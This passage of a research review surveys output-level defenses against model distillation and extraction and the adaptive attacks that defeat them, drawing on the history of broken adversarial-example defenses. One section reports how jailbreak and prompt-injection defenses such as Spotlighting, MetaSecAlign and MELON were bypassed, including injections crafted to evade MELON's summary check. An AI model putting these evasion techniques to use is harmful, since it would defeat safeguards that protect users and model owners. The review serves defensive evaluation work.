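Antidistillation sampling uses a proxy student to calculate a penalty $\hat\Delta$ for each possible next token, which is large if training on that token would make the proxy worse at a chosen task. The defense adds $\lambda\hat\Delta$ to the teacher's log-probabilities, where $\lambda$ is the strength setting, to favor these harmful tokens. Calculating the penalty requires the proxy's parameters and a stored gradient, which records how the proxy's loss on that task changes with each parameter. An attacker who had both could compute the penalty for every token in a saved trace and delete or down-weight those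 with the largest penalties. If the attacker also knew $\lambda$ and the API returned the altered log-probabilities, they could subtract $\lambda\hat\Delta$ and recover the teacher's original probabilities.

The proxy does fairly well on the replacement test, because a provider can choose another small model and compute a new gradient once, before serving any customers. But the new model also has to be private. Savani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, which anyone can download, so an attacker could try the few most popular small models in turn.

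The extraction test is harder to pass. Antidistillation sampling is useful only if a proxy from one model family predicts which tokens will harm a student from another, and Savani and colleagues offer evidence that it does. But then the attacker's own small model may predict much the same tokens, and the attacker would not need to extract the secret. This inference is stronger the more closely the penalties from different proxies agree, and a drop in student accuracy is only indirect evidence of that agreement.

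Ullah and Khojasteh argue that their version has no fixed transformation for an attacker to invert, because the change depends on the input and on a proxy and gradient that the attacker cannot observe. This argument is reasonable against an attacker looking for one correction that works on every image, but it doesn't address one who guesses the proxy, and they leave a formal analysis of the inversion problem to future work. They also acknowledge that their defense returns the clean probabilities when the top two classes are nearly tied, so an attacker who knows the method and its threshold can pick out these replies. They made up 0.4% of replies at a strong setting. An optional change perturbs these replies as well and lowers teacher accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

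*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a more conventional secret, a hash key, to mark the teacher's text so that the owner can later detect a student trained on it. A proxy helps choose how to alter the token probabilities, but the key determines which tokens the scheme favors, and detection requires the key but not the proxy. The owner can generate a new key far more easily than a new model, although text already released still carries the mark made with the old key.

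If a defense uses fresh randomness instead of a fixed secret, an attacker may be able to average the randomness away by repeating queries. If it uses a hidden proxy, it makes sense to test it against one attacker who knows the method but has to guess the proxy, and another who has the proxy itself. If the second attacker's student does much better, the protection depends on keeping the proxy secret, and the provider has to guard it as carefully as the teacher's parameters.

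### Whether this attacker is too strong

No real attacker has free computation and full knowledge of the defense. Engineers and hardware cost money, companies can keep their settings private, and an attacker who has to work out the defense by trial and error will waste calls and may lose accounts. A defense that stops most attackers may be worth having even if the best one gets through. Assuming unlimited computation would also make the evaluation pointless, because the attacker could train an equally good model without the teacher.

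The last objection is right, but evaluators can address it simply by giving the same amount of computation to an attacker who never sees the teacher's outputs. Javaheri and colleagues made this comparison for reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and makes the correct ones more likely. Students trained with distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than those trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the teacher's outputs still helped.

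The objection about cost is weaker, because some useful attacks take few resources. Libon and colleagues improved their student considerably by deleting repeated passages from the traces, which requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. The attackers that providers worry about most also have money. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reported that the advisory calls distillation the core of such companies' development strategy. These are allegations by one government, but a company that relied on distillation that heavily would have good reason to pay for engineers and computing time.

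Javaheri and colleagues think the usual threat models underestimate the attacker. A rival laboratory would presumably use every API call and every hour of computing it had, yet in earlier evaluations the attacker stops after distillation. Their own computing budget also limited reinforcement learning to students of up to three billion parameters. So even when researchers treat the attacker's computation as free, they can end up testing with much less than a real attacker would have.

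Secrecy about the defense method can delay an attacker, but the attacker keeps the collected outputs. If the method leaks a year later, the attacker can clean the old data and train again, so the method has to stay secret for as long as the data is useful.

A defense that holds against the strong attacker will also hold against anyone with fewer resources and less knowledge. A defense that fails against the strong attacker may still stop a weaker one, so it is worth testing several attackers and stating which one each result concerns. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the threat model stated by the defense's designers. By that standard, the one-word prefill does not refute a claim about an API without prefilling, but a provider that offers prefilling should not rely on the defense.

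## Adaptive attacks and the record of broken adversarial-example defenses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model err. For a picture $x$ whose true class is $c^*(x)$, the attacker looks for a picture $x'$ with

$$\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad c(x')\ne c^*(x)$$

Here $c(x')$ is the classifier's answer and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the size of the change. Tests on CIFAR-10 often set $\epsilon$ at about 0.031, which lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change. To find $x'$, attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. They take a small step in that direction and repeat, often hundreds of times.

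Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to defend against adversarial examples. Many published defenses looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. This record matters for distillation because most output-level defenses have so far been tested only against attacks that were not designed to beat them.

### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defense has been fully specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model. Running a standard attack for longer, or running ten similar attacks instead of one, does not count as an adaptive attack.

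*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values survive, so the output can change abruptly. The designers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps, but the attack still made no steady progress and seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture, which smoothed out the abrupt changes. Accuracy on attacked pictures fell to 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% the designers had claimed.

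An attack that is adaptive against one defense may not be adaptive against another. For example, one defense detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and checking whether the model's scores shift abnormally. Its designers tested it with a standard attack on randomized defenses, which averages over the noise. But their attack still tried to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class, and the detector picks up abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but altered the picture so that its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Their attack reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% the designers had claimed to 0%.

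### How gradient masking misleads a test

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defense's design necessarily has this effect. One of their examples is thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value with a row of binary digits.

For example, suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel and answers "cat" up to a brightness of 0.70 and "dog" above that. The pixel's brightness is 0.69, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.031. If the classifier's scores vary smoothly with brightness, the gradient shows that a brighter pixel makes "dog" more likely. The attacker raises the brightness to 0.71, and the answer changes to "dog".

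The defender now adds an encoder that turns each brightness into ten digits, one for each tenth. Every brightness above 0.60 and up to 0.70, including 0.69, becomes 1111110000. A very small change from 0.69 doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. The attack therefore leaves the brightness at 0.69, and the defender counts the picture as protected. But raising the brightness to 0.71 changes the code to 1111111000, and the classifier still outputs "dog".

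To get around this, the attacker uses the real encoder to compute the classifier's answer but replaces it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The gradient is only approximate, but over many steps it is good enough. Thermometer encoding's designers had built their own attack, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the smooth substitute, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at the same $\epsilon$ and to 1% at about half that $\epsilon$.

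Gradients can also fail because a defense is random, so the attacker averages over many random draws. They can shrink to nothing or explode when a defense runs a long chain of computations, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the chain. One warning sign of gradient masking is that an attack works better without the gradient than with it. Against a version of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own gradient attack reduced it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defense can show none of them and still rely on masking.

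### How published defenses fared

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that each could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The two that held up used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

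In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues urged designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defenses. They saw no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in an earlier paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not saying this explicitly, because other researchers were citing the paper to justify the same weak test.

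According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they chose thirteen recent defenses from major conferences to cover a range of ideas, they found better attacks on every one, using already well-known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack from an earlier paper or optimized their attack for the wrong goal. An adaptive test by a defense's own designers is therefore weak evidence that the defense works if they did not try very hard to break it.

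The same problem reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce harmful material. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

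The table shows some of the changes. A good defense has high accuracy on attacked pictures but a low attack success rate.

| Defense | What it does | Measure | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads each picture at random | Accuracy | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Replaces a picture with a more typical one close to it | Accuracy | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
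| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separately trained detector for each class | Accuracy | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Attack success | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | Attack success | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |

Attacks on MELON, one of the twelve language-model defenses, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden instruction to summarize the material. If the model takes the same actions both times, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. When the attacker knew how it worked, the search found injections that told the model to ignore them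 if it was writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

### Attackers who train on altered data

In these cases the defender runs the model under attack, whereas a distiller trains a separate model on whatever the provider releases. Tools that protect artists from imitation are a closer precedent. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth make faint changes to an artist's pictures before they are published, so that an image generator trained on them fails to learn the artist's style.

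Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that Glaze protected much less well than reported when they trained the generator with an ordinary public script, even before they tried to get around the protection. This script differed from the one behind the reported results mainly in software library, model and training settings. This is the problem of the unknown student recipe, although the public script also imitated unprotected art better, so it was a stronger recipe in general.

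Hönig and colleagues then slightly changed an attack that Glaze's developers had tried. The developers had compressed the protected pictures and enlarged them with an AI tool, and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues added random noise instead of compressing, because the enlarging tool had been trained on noisy pictures and could clean them up. This removed much of the protection. They tested the three protection tools on the work of ten artists and asked paid online raters to compare the imitations with ones made from unprotected art. The best imitations could be indistinguishable in quality from these. Most of the artists they approached declined to take part, so the results mostly reflect the judgment of non-artists.

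Antidistillation sampling also relies on a perturbation tuned to a model that the defender chose. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one training step on an output $y$ changes the proxy student's loss $L$ on the chosen task by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla \ell(y;\theta_P)$$

where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's parameters and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on $y$. The defense favors outputs that make this number positive. But the calculation holds only for those parameters, that loss and that text, and the attacker can change all three. As with gradient masking, the defense interferes with one gradient calculation, and the attacker can look for another that works.

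Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial examples made on one network often fail on another, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Antidistillation sampling and Glaze shift this problem from the attacker to the defender, who has to design the perturbation without knowing which model it must harm.

The comparison with gradient masking is limited because masking leaves the classifier's mistakes in place for a better search to find, while antidistillation sampling changes which tokens the teacher writes, so the attacker never receives the original trace. A different training loss can't restore a necessary step that the new trace lacks. To distinguish missing information from information the student failed to use, an evaluator can keep the collected outputs fixed and change only the student's training recipe. Any recovered accuracy must come from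 information still in the outputs or from the better recipe itself, and running the same recipe on undefended outputs shows how much the recipe contributes. The recovery that Libon and colleagues got by deleting repeated passages suggests that at least some of the reported protection depended on the student training on the raw text.

Privacy research provides another precedent in which attackers train models. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In a strong version of the attack, the attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, applied adapted versions of this attack to five defenses that had no mathematical guarantee. They measured about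 ten times as much leakage as in earlier tests, and the defenses' ranking changed.

That tenfold difference reflects both adaptation and a change of metric, because Aerni and colleagues measured leakage on the most vulnerable records instead of averaging over all of them. This metric makes sense for privacy, because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from the safety of everyone else's. A distiller usually wants a student that does well on average, so the tenfold difference can't be applied to distillation. Aerni and colleagues' comparison with DP-SGD, an older method that adds noise during training, is more relevant. When they tuned DP-SGD for accuracy rather than for a meaningful privacy guarantee, it protected better than all five newer defenses at similar accuracy.

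### The argument from precedent

The argument from this record to model stealing has four premises:

1. In neighboring fields, most of the defenses that researchers re-examined were much weaker than their designers' tests suggested.
2. The main reason was poor testing, rather than something peculiar to images or chatbots.
3. Researchers have tested output-level defenses against distillation in a similar way.
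4. A distiller has enough freedom to adapt.

If all four hold, the reported protection against distillation is probably too high for any defense that nobody has seriously tried to get around. These defenses may still be useful.

The counts support the claim that most re-examined defenses were much weaker than reported, but the studies aren't independent. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the last two as well as the work on art protection and privacy. Researchers who look for defenses to break may also choose ones that seem breakable. This is less of a worry for the 2018 study, which took all the eligible defenses from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues say they didn't leave out any of their chosen defenses because of the results. The designers of all but one of those defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of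 the remaining one did not reply.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make a large difference when the standard attack is already strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks for a given defense from reusable parts. In a test on 24 defenses, its attacks were clearly stronger than the best existing tool's on ten models, producing 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples, and similar or stronger on the rest. The result also counts against the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since the tool automates at least part of the work.

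There is good evidence that poor testing was a common cause of these failures, since the same pattern appeared with images, text, art and privacy, and attackers mostly used known techniques. But adversarial examples are also hard to stop. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that adversarial training, which survives adaptive tests, scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Defenses with mathematical guarantees usually cover only very small changes, and an attacker can make larger ones that a person still wouldn't notice. Better tests would have exposed the failed defenses sooner, but they wouldn't have made adversarial examples easier to stop. This record doesn't show whether distillation is equally hard to prevent.

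Testing in the original papers on language-model defenses clearly resembles testing in adversarial-example research in 2017, since the student was passive in all seven evaluations that Libon and colleagues list. The resemblance is weaker for the later tests by Allouah and colleagues and by Javaheri and colleagues, which used stronger attackers.

The claim about the distiller's freedom needs qualifying, because most of the attackers in the image studies had the complete model and could compute gradients through it, while a distiller sees only outputs. But the forgers in the art study were similarly limited to the protected pictures, and their most successful methods didn't need access to the image generator's internals.

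### How far the analogy goes

The best case against the analogy starts with how slowly a distiller can test ideas. Someone attacking an image classifier can try thousands of small changes and see at once whether each one works. A distiller has to train a student and run a benchmark to test a single recipe, and chance variation can hide a small improvement. A distiller's success is also a matter of degree. One working jailbreak may be enough to get a dangerous answer, but a distiller needs thousands of useful traces, and a defense that makes the student slightly worse still helps. The provider can also change its defense at any time. Most importantly, it decides what to release, so it can remove information rather than just make it harder to use.

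The cost of training slows an attacker but is unlikely to stop a well-funded one. Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models for one privacy experiment in an academic project. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense for image classifiers is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That rule doesn't carry over to distillation, where a large enough increase in cost does protect the teacher.

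The objection about degrees of success is correct, so an adaptive test of a distillation defense should report how much of the gain from distillation the attacker keeps, instead of calling the defense broken or intact. But degrees of success also help the attacker, who can benefit from a partial recovery.

Changing the defense works better against jailbreaks than against distillation. Blocking a jailbreak stops the old prompt from working, but changing an output-level defense doesn't alter the outputs an attacker has already saved, and the attacker can keep trying new recipes on them. Hönig and colleagues call this a second-mover advantage. After they disclosed their attacks, Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to stop those attacks, but an update can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. A new defense still matters to a distiller who hasn't collected enough data or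 who wants to copy a newer teacher.

The point about removing information is the strongest part of the objection. Art protection has to leave the picture looking almost the same, so a better method can still learn the style. An output-level defense that mixes harmful tokens into a trace of good reasoning has a similar problem, because an attacker may be able to separate the two. A provider that returns only a short summary gives the attacker less to recover, so the record of broken defenses is much weaker evidence against that approach, although customers also lose the reasoning.

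## Perturbed classifier outputs and the attacks that undo them

Most output-level defenses for image classifiers distort the teacher's probabilities, aiming to mislead a student model while making the outputs only slightly less useful to customers. Later papers repeatedly compare their methods with four designs from 2018 to 2022. A photograph of a BMW can illustrate how these designs differ. The teacher's clean output for it is 0.90 for "BMW", 0.08 for "garbage truck" and 0.02 for "carrot".

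### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, pass each probability through a curve that pulls high values down and pushes low values up:

$$\tilde y_j=\alpha\Big(y_j-\beta\big[s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j))-\tfrac12\big]\Big),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength, $\gamma$ sets the shape of the curve, and $\alpha$ rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the defense returns roughly (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) for the BMW photograph. "BMW" still has the highest probability, but the student no longer learns that a garbage truck is four times as likely as a carrot. Two different clean values can also produce the same returned value, so the perturbation has no simple inverse.

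Lee and colleagues tested the defense on five image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, with 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 82% to 40%, while the teacher's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, agreement fell from 48% to 2%.

The distortion was very large, though. On MNIST, each of the ten probabilities moved by 0.17 on average, for a total L1 distance of about 1.7 out of a possible 2. A teacher that was almost certain of a digit would have returned a probability of only about 15% for it. For their main results, Lee and colleagues also tuned the defense against the same attack they tested it on, searching for settings that cut the student's accuracy by at least 20%.

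The evaluation of the reverse sigmoid defense also included three attackers who knew about it. One built the reverse sigmoid into the student, and another trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The third used 16,670 pairs of clean and distorted outputs to train a small network to turn distorted outputs back into clean ones. On CIFAR-10, these attackers reached 10%, 18% and 22% agreement, while an attacker who used only hard labels reached 78%.

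The three low figures are hard to trust. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The inversion network brought the probabilities closer to the clean ones, yet the student trained on them scored below the 40% reached by a student that ignored the defense. Better labels shouldn't produce a worse student, so something probably went wrong in the attack. This pattern resembles the warning signs of gradient masking.

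### Steering the student's gradient

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, aim at the training process. A student trained with cross-entropy changes its parameters along the direction $G^\top y$, where each row of the table $G$ shows how the parameters affect the log-probability of one class. If the API returns $\tilde y$ instead of $y$, the student moves along $G^\top\tilde y$. Their method, MAD (maximizing angular deviation), looks for the output that turns this direction furthest from the right one:

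$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|_2}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|_2}\right\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\epsilon$$

The defender computes $G$ on a proxy student. Oddly, a proxy with random, untrained parameters worked best.

The search tries every output that puts all the probability on a single class, picks the one that turns the gradient most, and mixes it into the clean output until the change reaches $\epsilon$. If it picks "carrot" and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the classifier returns (0.67, 0.06, 0.27) for the BMW photograph.

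Orekondy and colleagues defended six classifiers against four published attacks, with 50,000 queries each. MAD reduced student accuracy by 30–53% on MNIST and by 13–28% on CUB200, a set of bird pictures, while reducing teacher accuracy by 1–2%. They also report that the student's error rate became up to 85 times as high, but this ratio is less impressive than it seems because the best copy made without the defense misclassified only 0.9% of the MNIST test pictures.

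The weakness of this evaluation is that the main comparison used attacks designed for clean outputs, mostly in their default configurations. Orekondy and colleagues also studied countermeasures to the defense, but *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives reason to expect that better ones exist. Kariyappa and Qureshi increased MAD's perturbation until the teacher's accuracy fell to zero, and students still reached close to 50% accuracy on MNIST and Flowers-17. The teacher's top answer was then always wrong, and so useless to customers, but its probabilities still contained a good deal of information about the right answer.

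Mazeika and colleagues replace MAD's angle with a push in a direction $z$ of the defender's choosing. Their method, gradient redirection, keeps the same limit on the change but solves

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^\top\tilde y,\,z\rangle$$

This problem has an exact solution that is quick to compute. The $k$-th entry of $Gz$ is how much a unit of probability on class $k$ contributes to the push. The defender sorts the classes by this number, adds $\epsilon/2$ to the highest class, and takes the same amount from the lowest, moving to the next lowest whenever a class reaches zero. If "carrot" has the highest number and "BMW" the lowest, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 gives (0.65, 0.08, 0.27). MAD needs a separate gradient for every class, while gradient redirection adds roughly as much computation as three more runs of the proxy.

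In the full defense, GRAD², $z$ is a list of ones. Because this direction is the same for every picture, the small pushes add up during training instead of canceling out, even though the direction itself is not especially harmful to a student.

Mazeika and colleagues gave GRAD² an advantage that a provider would not have by training its proxy on the attacker's queries. They assumed the attacker sends all the queries in one batch before training the student, but a real API has to answer early queries before it sees later ones. They tried only one countermeasure, training on hard labels, which mostly made the student worse but helped against the defense's more aggressive settings.

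### Wrong answers to unusual pictures

Adaptive Misinformation, the defense that Kariyappa and Qureshi propose, leaves most customers' answers alone. It mixes the teacher's output $f(x)$ with the output of a second network $g(x)$:

$$\tilde y=(1-a)\,f(x)+a\,g(x),\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

The second network learns to give the true class a low probability. The mixing weight $a$ depends on $y_{\max}$, the teacher's highest probability for the picture, and on a threshold $\tau$. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes $a$ change sharply at the threshold. The second network contributes less than 0.01% of the answer when $y_{\max}$ is 0.01 above $\tau$, and almost all of it when $y_{\max}$ is 0.01 below. With a threshold of 0.80, the defense would return the teacher's answer for the BMW photograph unchanged.

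This defense assumes that attackers rarely have pictures like the teacher's training data. Someone who wants to copy a classifier of dog breeds may send it cats, the teacher will be unsure about them, and the attacker will collect wrong answers. On Flowers-17, a student trained on 50,000 replies to unrelated pictures reached 14.3% accuracy under this defense, compared with 63.6% under MAD. The teacher scored about 91% under both defenses and 98.2% without one, so this comparison comes from a setting that lowers accuracy for customers by about seven points. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) shows a similar loss on CIFAR-10, where stricter thresholds lowered the teacher's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

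Kariyappa and Qureshi tested an attacker who trains on hard labels, but they only discussed attacks more specific to their defense. For example, an attacker could keep just the confident replies, since those probably came from the real teacher. They argue plausibly that few such replies would remain and that the provider could make the teacher and the second network equally confident, but they ran no experiment on either point. Later work did not always use a stronger attacker. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the second network with reverse-sigmoid noise and still assumes an attacker who labels a dataset with the returned probabilities and trains on it.

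The larger problem is the assumption that attackers send unusual pictures, which *MISLEADER* (2025) calls increasingly unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested this assumption by giving one attacker pictures from ImageNet classes that overlap with the teacher's and another attacker pictures of unrelated things. The table shows the student's error on CIFAR-10 when the defense adds one or five points to the teacher's error.

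| Defense | Related pictures, 1 point | Related pictures, 5 points | Unrelated pictures, 1 point | Unrelated pictures, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Random wrong class mixed in | 9.8% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 10.4% | 16.3% | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| MAD | 12.6% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 25.9% |
| GRAD² | 16.4% | 23.4% | 17.5% | 22.4% |

At five points, Adaptive Misinformation added 11.5 points of error for the attacker with unrelated pictures but only 7.3 for the attacker with related ones. But the premise doesn't fail on bird pictures, where the student's error with related queries was 66.8% under Adaptive Misinformation and 60.7% under GRAD². A picture can evidently be unusual for the teacher even when the classes overlap.

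GRAD²'s designers ran the comparison using only passive students, so it can't show how the defenses rank when the attacker repairs the data.

### Asking the same question many times

When a defense adds fresh random noise to every reply, averaging the replies to $n$ identical queries divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so 100 queries reduce it by 90%. Averaging doesn't help against the reverse sigmoid or MAD with a fixed proxy, because both always return the same output for the same image.

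Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, ran an unusually thorough test of averaging. ADAGE protects graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, for example scientific papers linked by shared authors. The provider divides its training graph into communities of closely connected nodes and records the share $c$ of communities that each account's queries have touched. A customer interested in one field touches few communities, while an attacker who wants the whole model touches many. When the API returns class probabilities, it swaps the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability

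$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta(1-2c)}}$$

With $\eta=10$, the value Xu and colleagues use, a swap happens in 0.7% of replies when an account has covered 25% of the communities, in 50% of replies at 50% coverage, and in 99.3% at 75% coverage. If an API instead returns embeddings, the internal vectors the model computes for each node, ADAGE adds random noise that grows with coverage.

The test of the averaging attack against ADAGE used a graph of 3,025 papers in three classes. With 226 queries, a student trained on embeddings reached 87.3% accuracy without the defense and 32.0% with it. Repeating each query up to 200 times barely helped. The student improved at 1,000 repeats, and at 2,000 its accuracy was about 14% below that of the student trained without the defense. An evaluator who stopped at 200 repeats would have concluded that averaging doesn't work against ADAGE.

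If the student finished 14 points below 87%, averaging over 2,000 repeats recovered about three quarters of the 55 points that the defense took away, though Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. They are right that this takes many queries, since 226 nodes asked 2,000 times each come to 452,000 calls. The defense protects almost completely against an attacker who makes one call per prompt, but rather little against one who can make 2,000.

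Averaging is also an inefficient way to combine repeated replies when the API returns probabilities. Suppose the clean output for a paper is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Under ADAGE's swapping rule, the attacker can receive only that list, (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) or (0.02, 0.08, 0.90). The clean list is the only one that has a number in the same position as each of the other two. An attacker who has seen all three can therefore identify the clean one with certainty, which takes between five and six calls on average when swaps are almost certain. This works only if the model's own probabilities stay the same between calls, and Xu and colleagues did not test it. Still, a count of 2,000 repeats can mislead, because it applies to only one method of combining the replies.

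As an answer to averaging, Xu and colleagues propose giving the same query the same noise every time. The average of identical replies is just that reply, so both averaging and the comparison of swapped lists stop working. The provider has to fix the noise completely, though. Suppose it reused the same random draw $u$ but let the strength grow with coverage, so that two calls returned $r_1=e+\sigma_1u$ and $r_2=e+\sigma_2u$ for the clean embedding $e$. An attacker who knew both strengths could then compute

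$$e=\frac{\sigma_2r_1-\sigma_1r_2}{\sigma_2-\sigma_1}$$

and would need two calls instead of 2,000.

Fixing the noise for each input protects against exact repeats of a query but not near repeats. An attacker copying an image classifier can shift a picture by one pixel or brighten it slightly. The clean output will hardly change, but a defense that derives its noise from the exact input will add different noise. The provider could derive the noise from a coarse version of the picture so that near copies share it, and the attacker could respond with larger changes. The reverse sigmoid is also safe against near repeats because its distortion depends only on the probabilities, which are nearly the same for near copies. MAD may be less safe if a small change to the picture switches the class toward which it distorts the output.

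ADAGE also tracks each account separately, so an attacker can spread queries over several accounts and keep coverage low on each. Xu and colleagues respond with identity checks, extra costs for each account, and a different scrambling of the embeddings for each user. In another test, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the communities so it could keep most queries inside one of them. The attacker's student model reached 55.2%, well above 32.0% but far below 87.3%, because its training data covered only part of the graph.

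### Estimating the clean output

If a defense distorts outputs in a repeatable way, an attacker can try to reverse the distortion. Lee and colleagues (2018) tried this with an inversion network, without success. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general attack with two parts. The first detects how the provider has perturbed the outputs, and the second restores them so that any ordinary extraction attack can train on the result. An attacker can prepare this kind of recovery on practice classifiers, without querying the target's API.

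Recovery doesn't require a unique inverse. Where several clean outputs could have led to the same reply, Bayes' rule gives the average of the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one is:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid\tilde y]=\frac{\sum_y y\,p(\tilde y\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_y p(\tilde y\mid y)\,p(y)}$$

The reverse-sigmoid reply (0.66, 0.17, 0.17), rounded to two decimals, could have come from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) or (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). If the attacker's practice classifiers rank trucks above carrots for nine out of ten pictures of cars, the estimate is (0.90, 0.074, 0.026), which is close to the original. Lee and colleagues had counted on such ambiguity to stop an attacker from choosing between the candidates, and correctly noted that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of classes. But most of the combinations are implausible, and an attacker with a good idea of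 what clean outputs look like can ignore them.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, designed a defense around an attacker who applies a recovery step $r$ before training. Their approach is information-theoretic, and its appeal comes from a standard inequality. If $Y$ is the clean output, $\tilde Y$ the returned one and $I$ the mutual information between two quantities, then

$$I(Y;\,r(\tilde Y))\le I(Y;\tilde Y)$$

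for every possible $r$. No processing of the reply can add information about the clean output that the reply did not contain. A defender who keeps the right-hand side small therefore doesn't need to guess which recovery method the attacker will use, whereas a defender who relies on a curve being hard to invert does.

Tang and colleagues conclude that earlier perturbation methods cannot effectively defend against the latest adaptive attacks, and they report that ModelGuard protects better while degrading customers' outputs less. They were promoting a new defense, but Chen and colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion about the older methods while trying to break them. Because the two teams had opposite aims, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the original results for the older defenses do not hold against an attacker who repairs the outputs.

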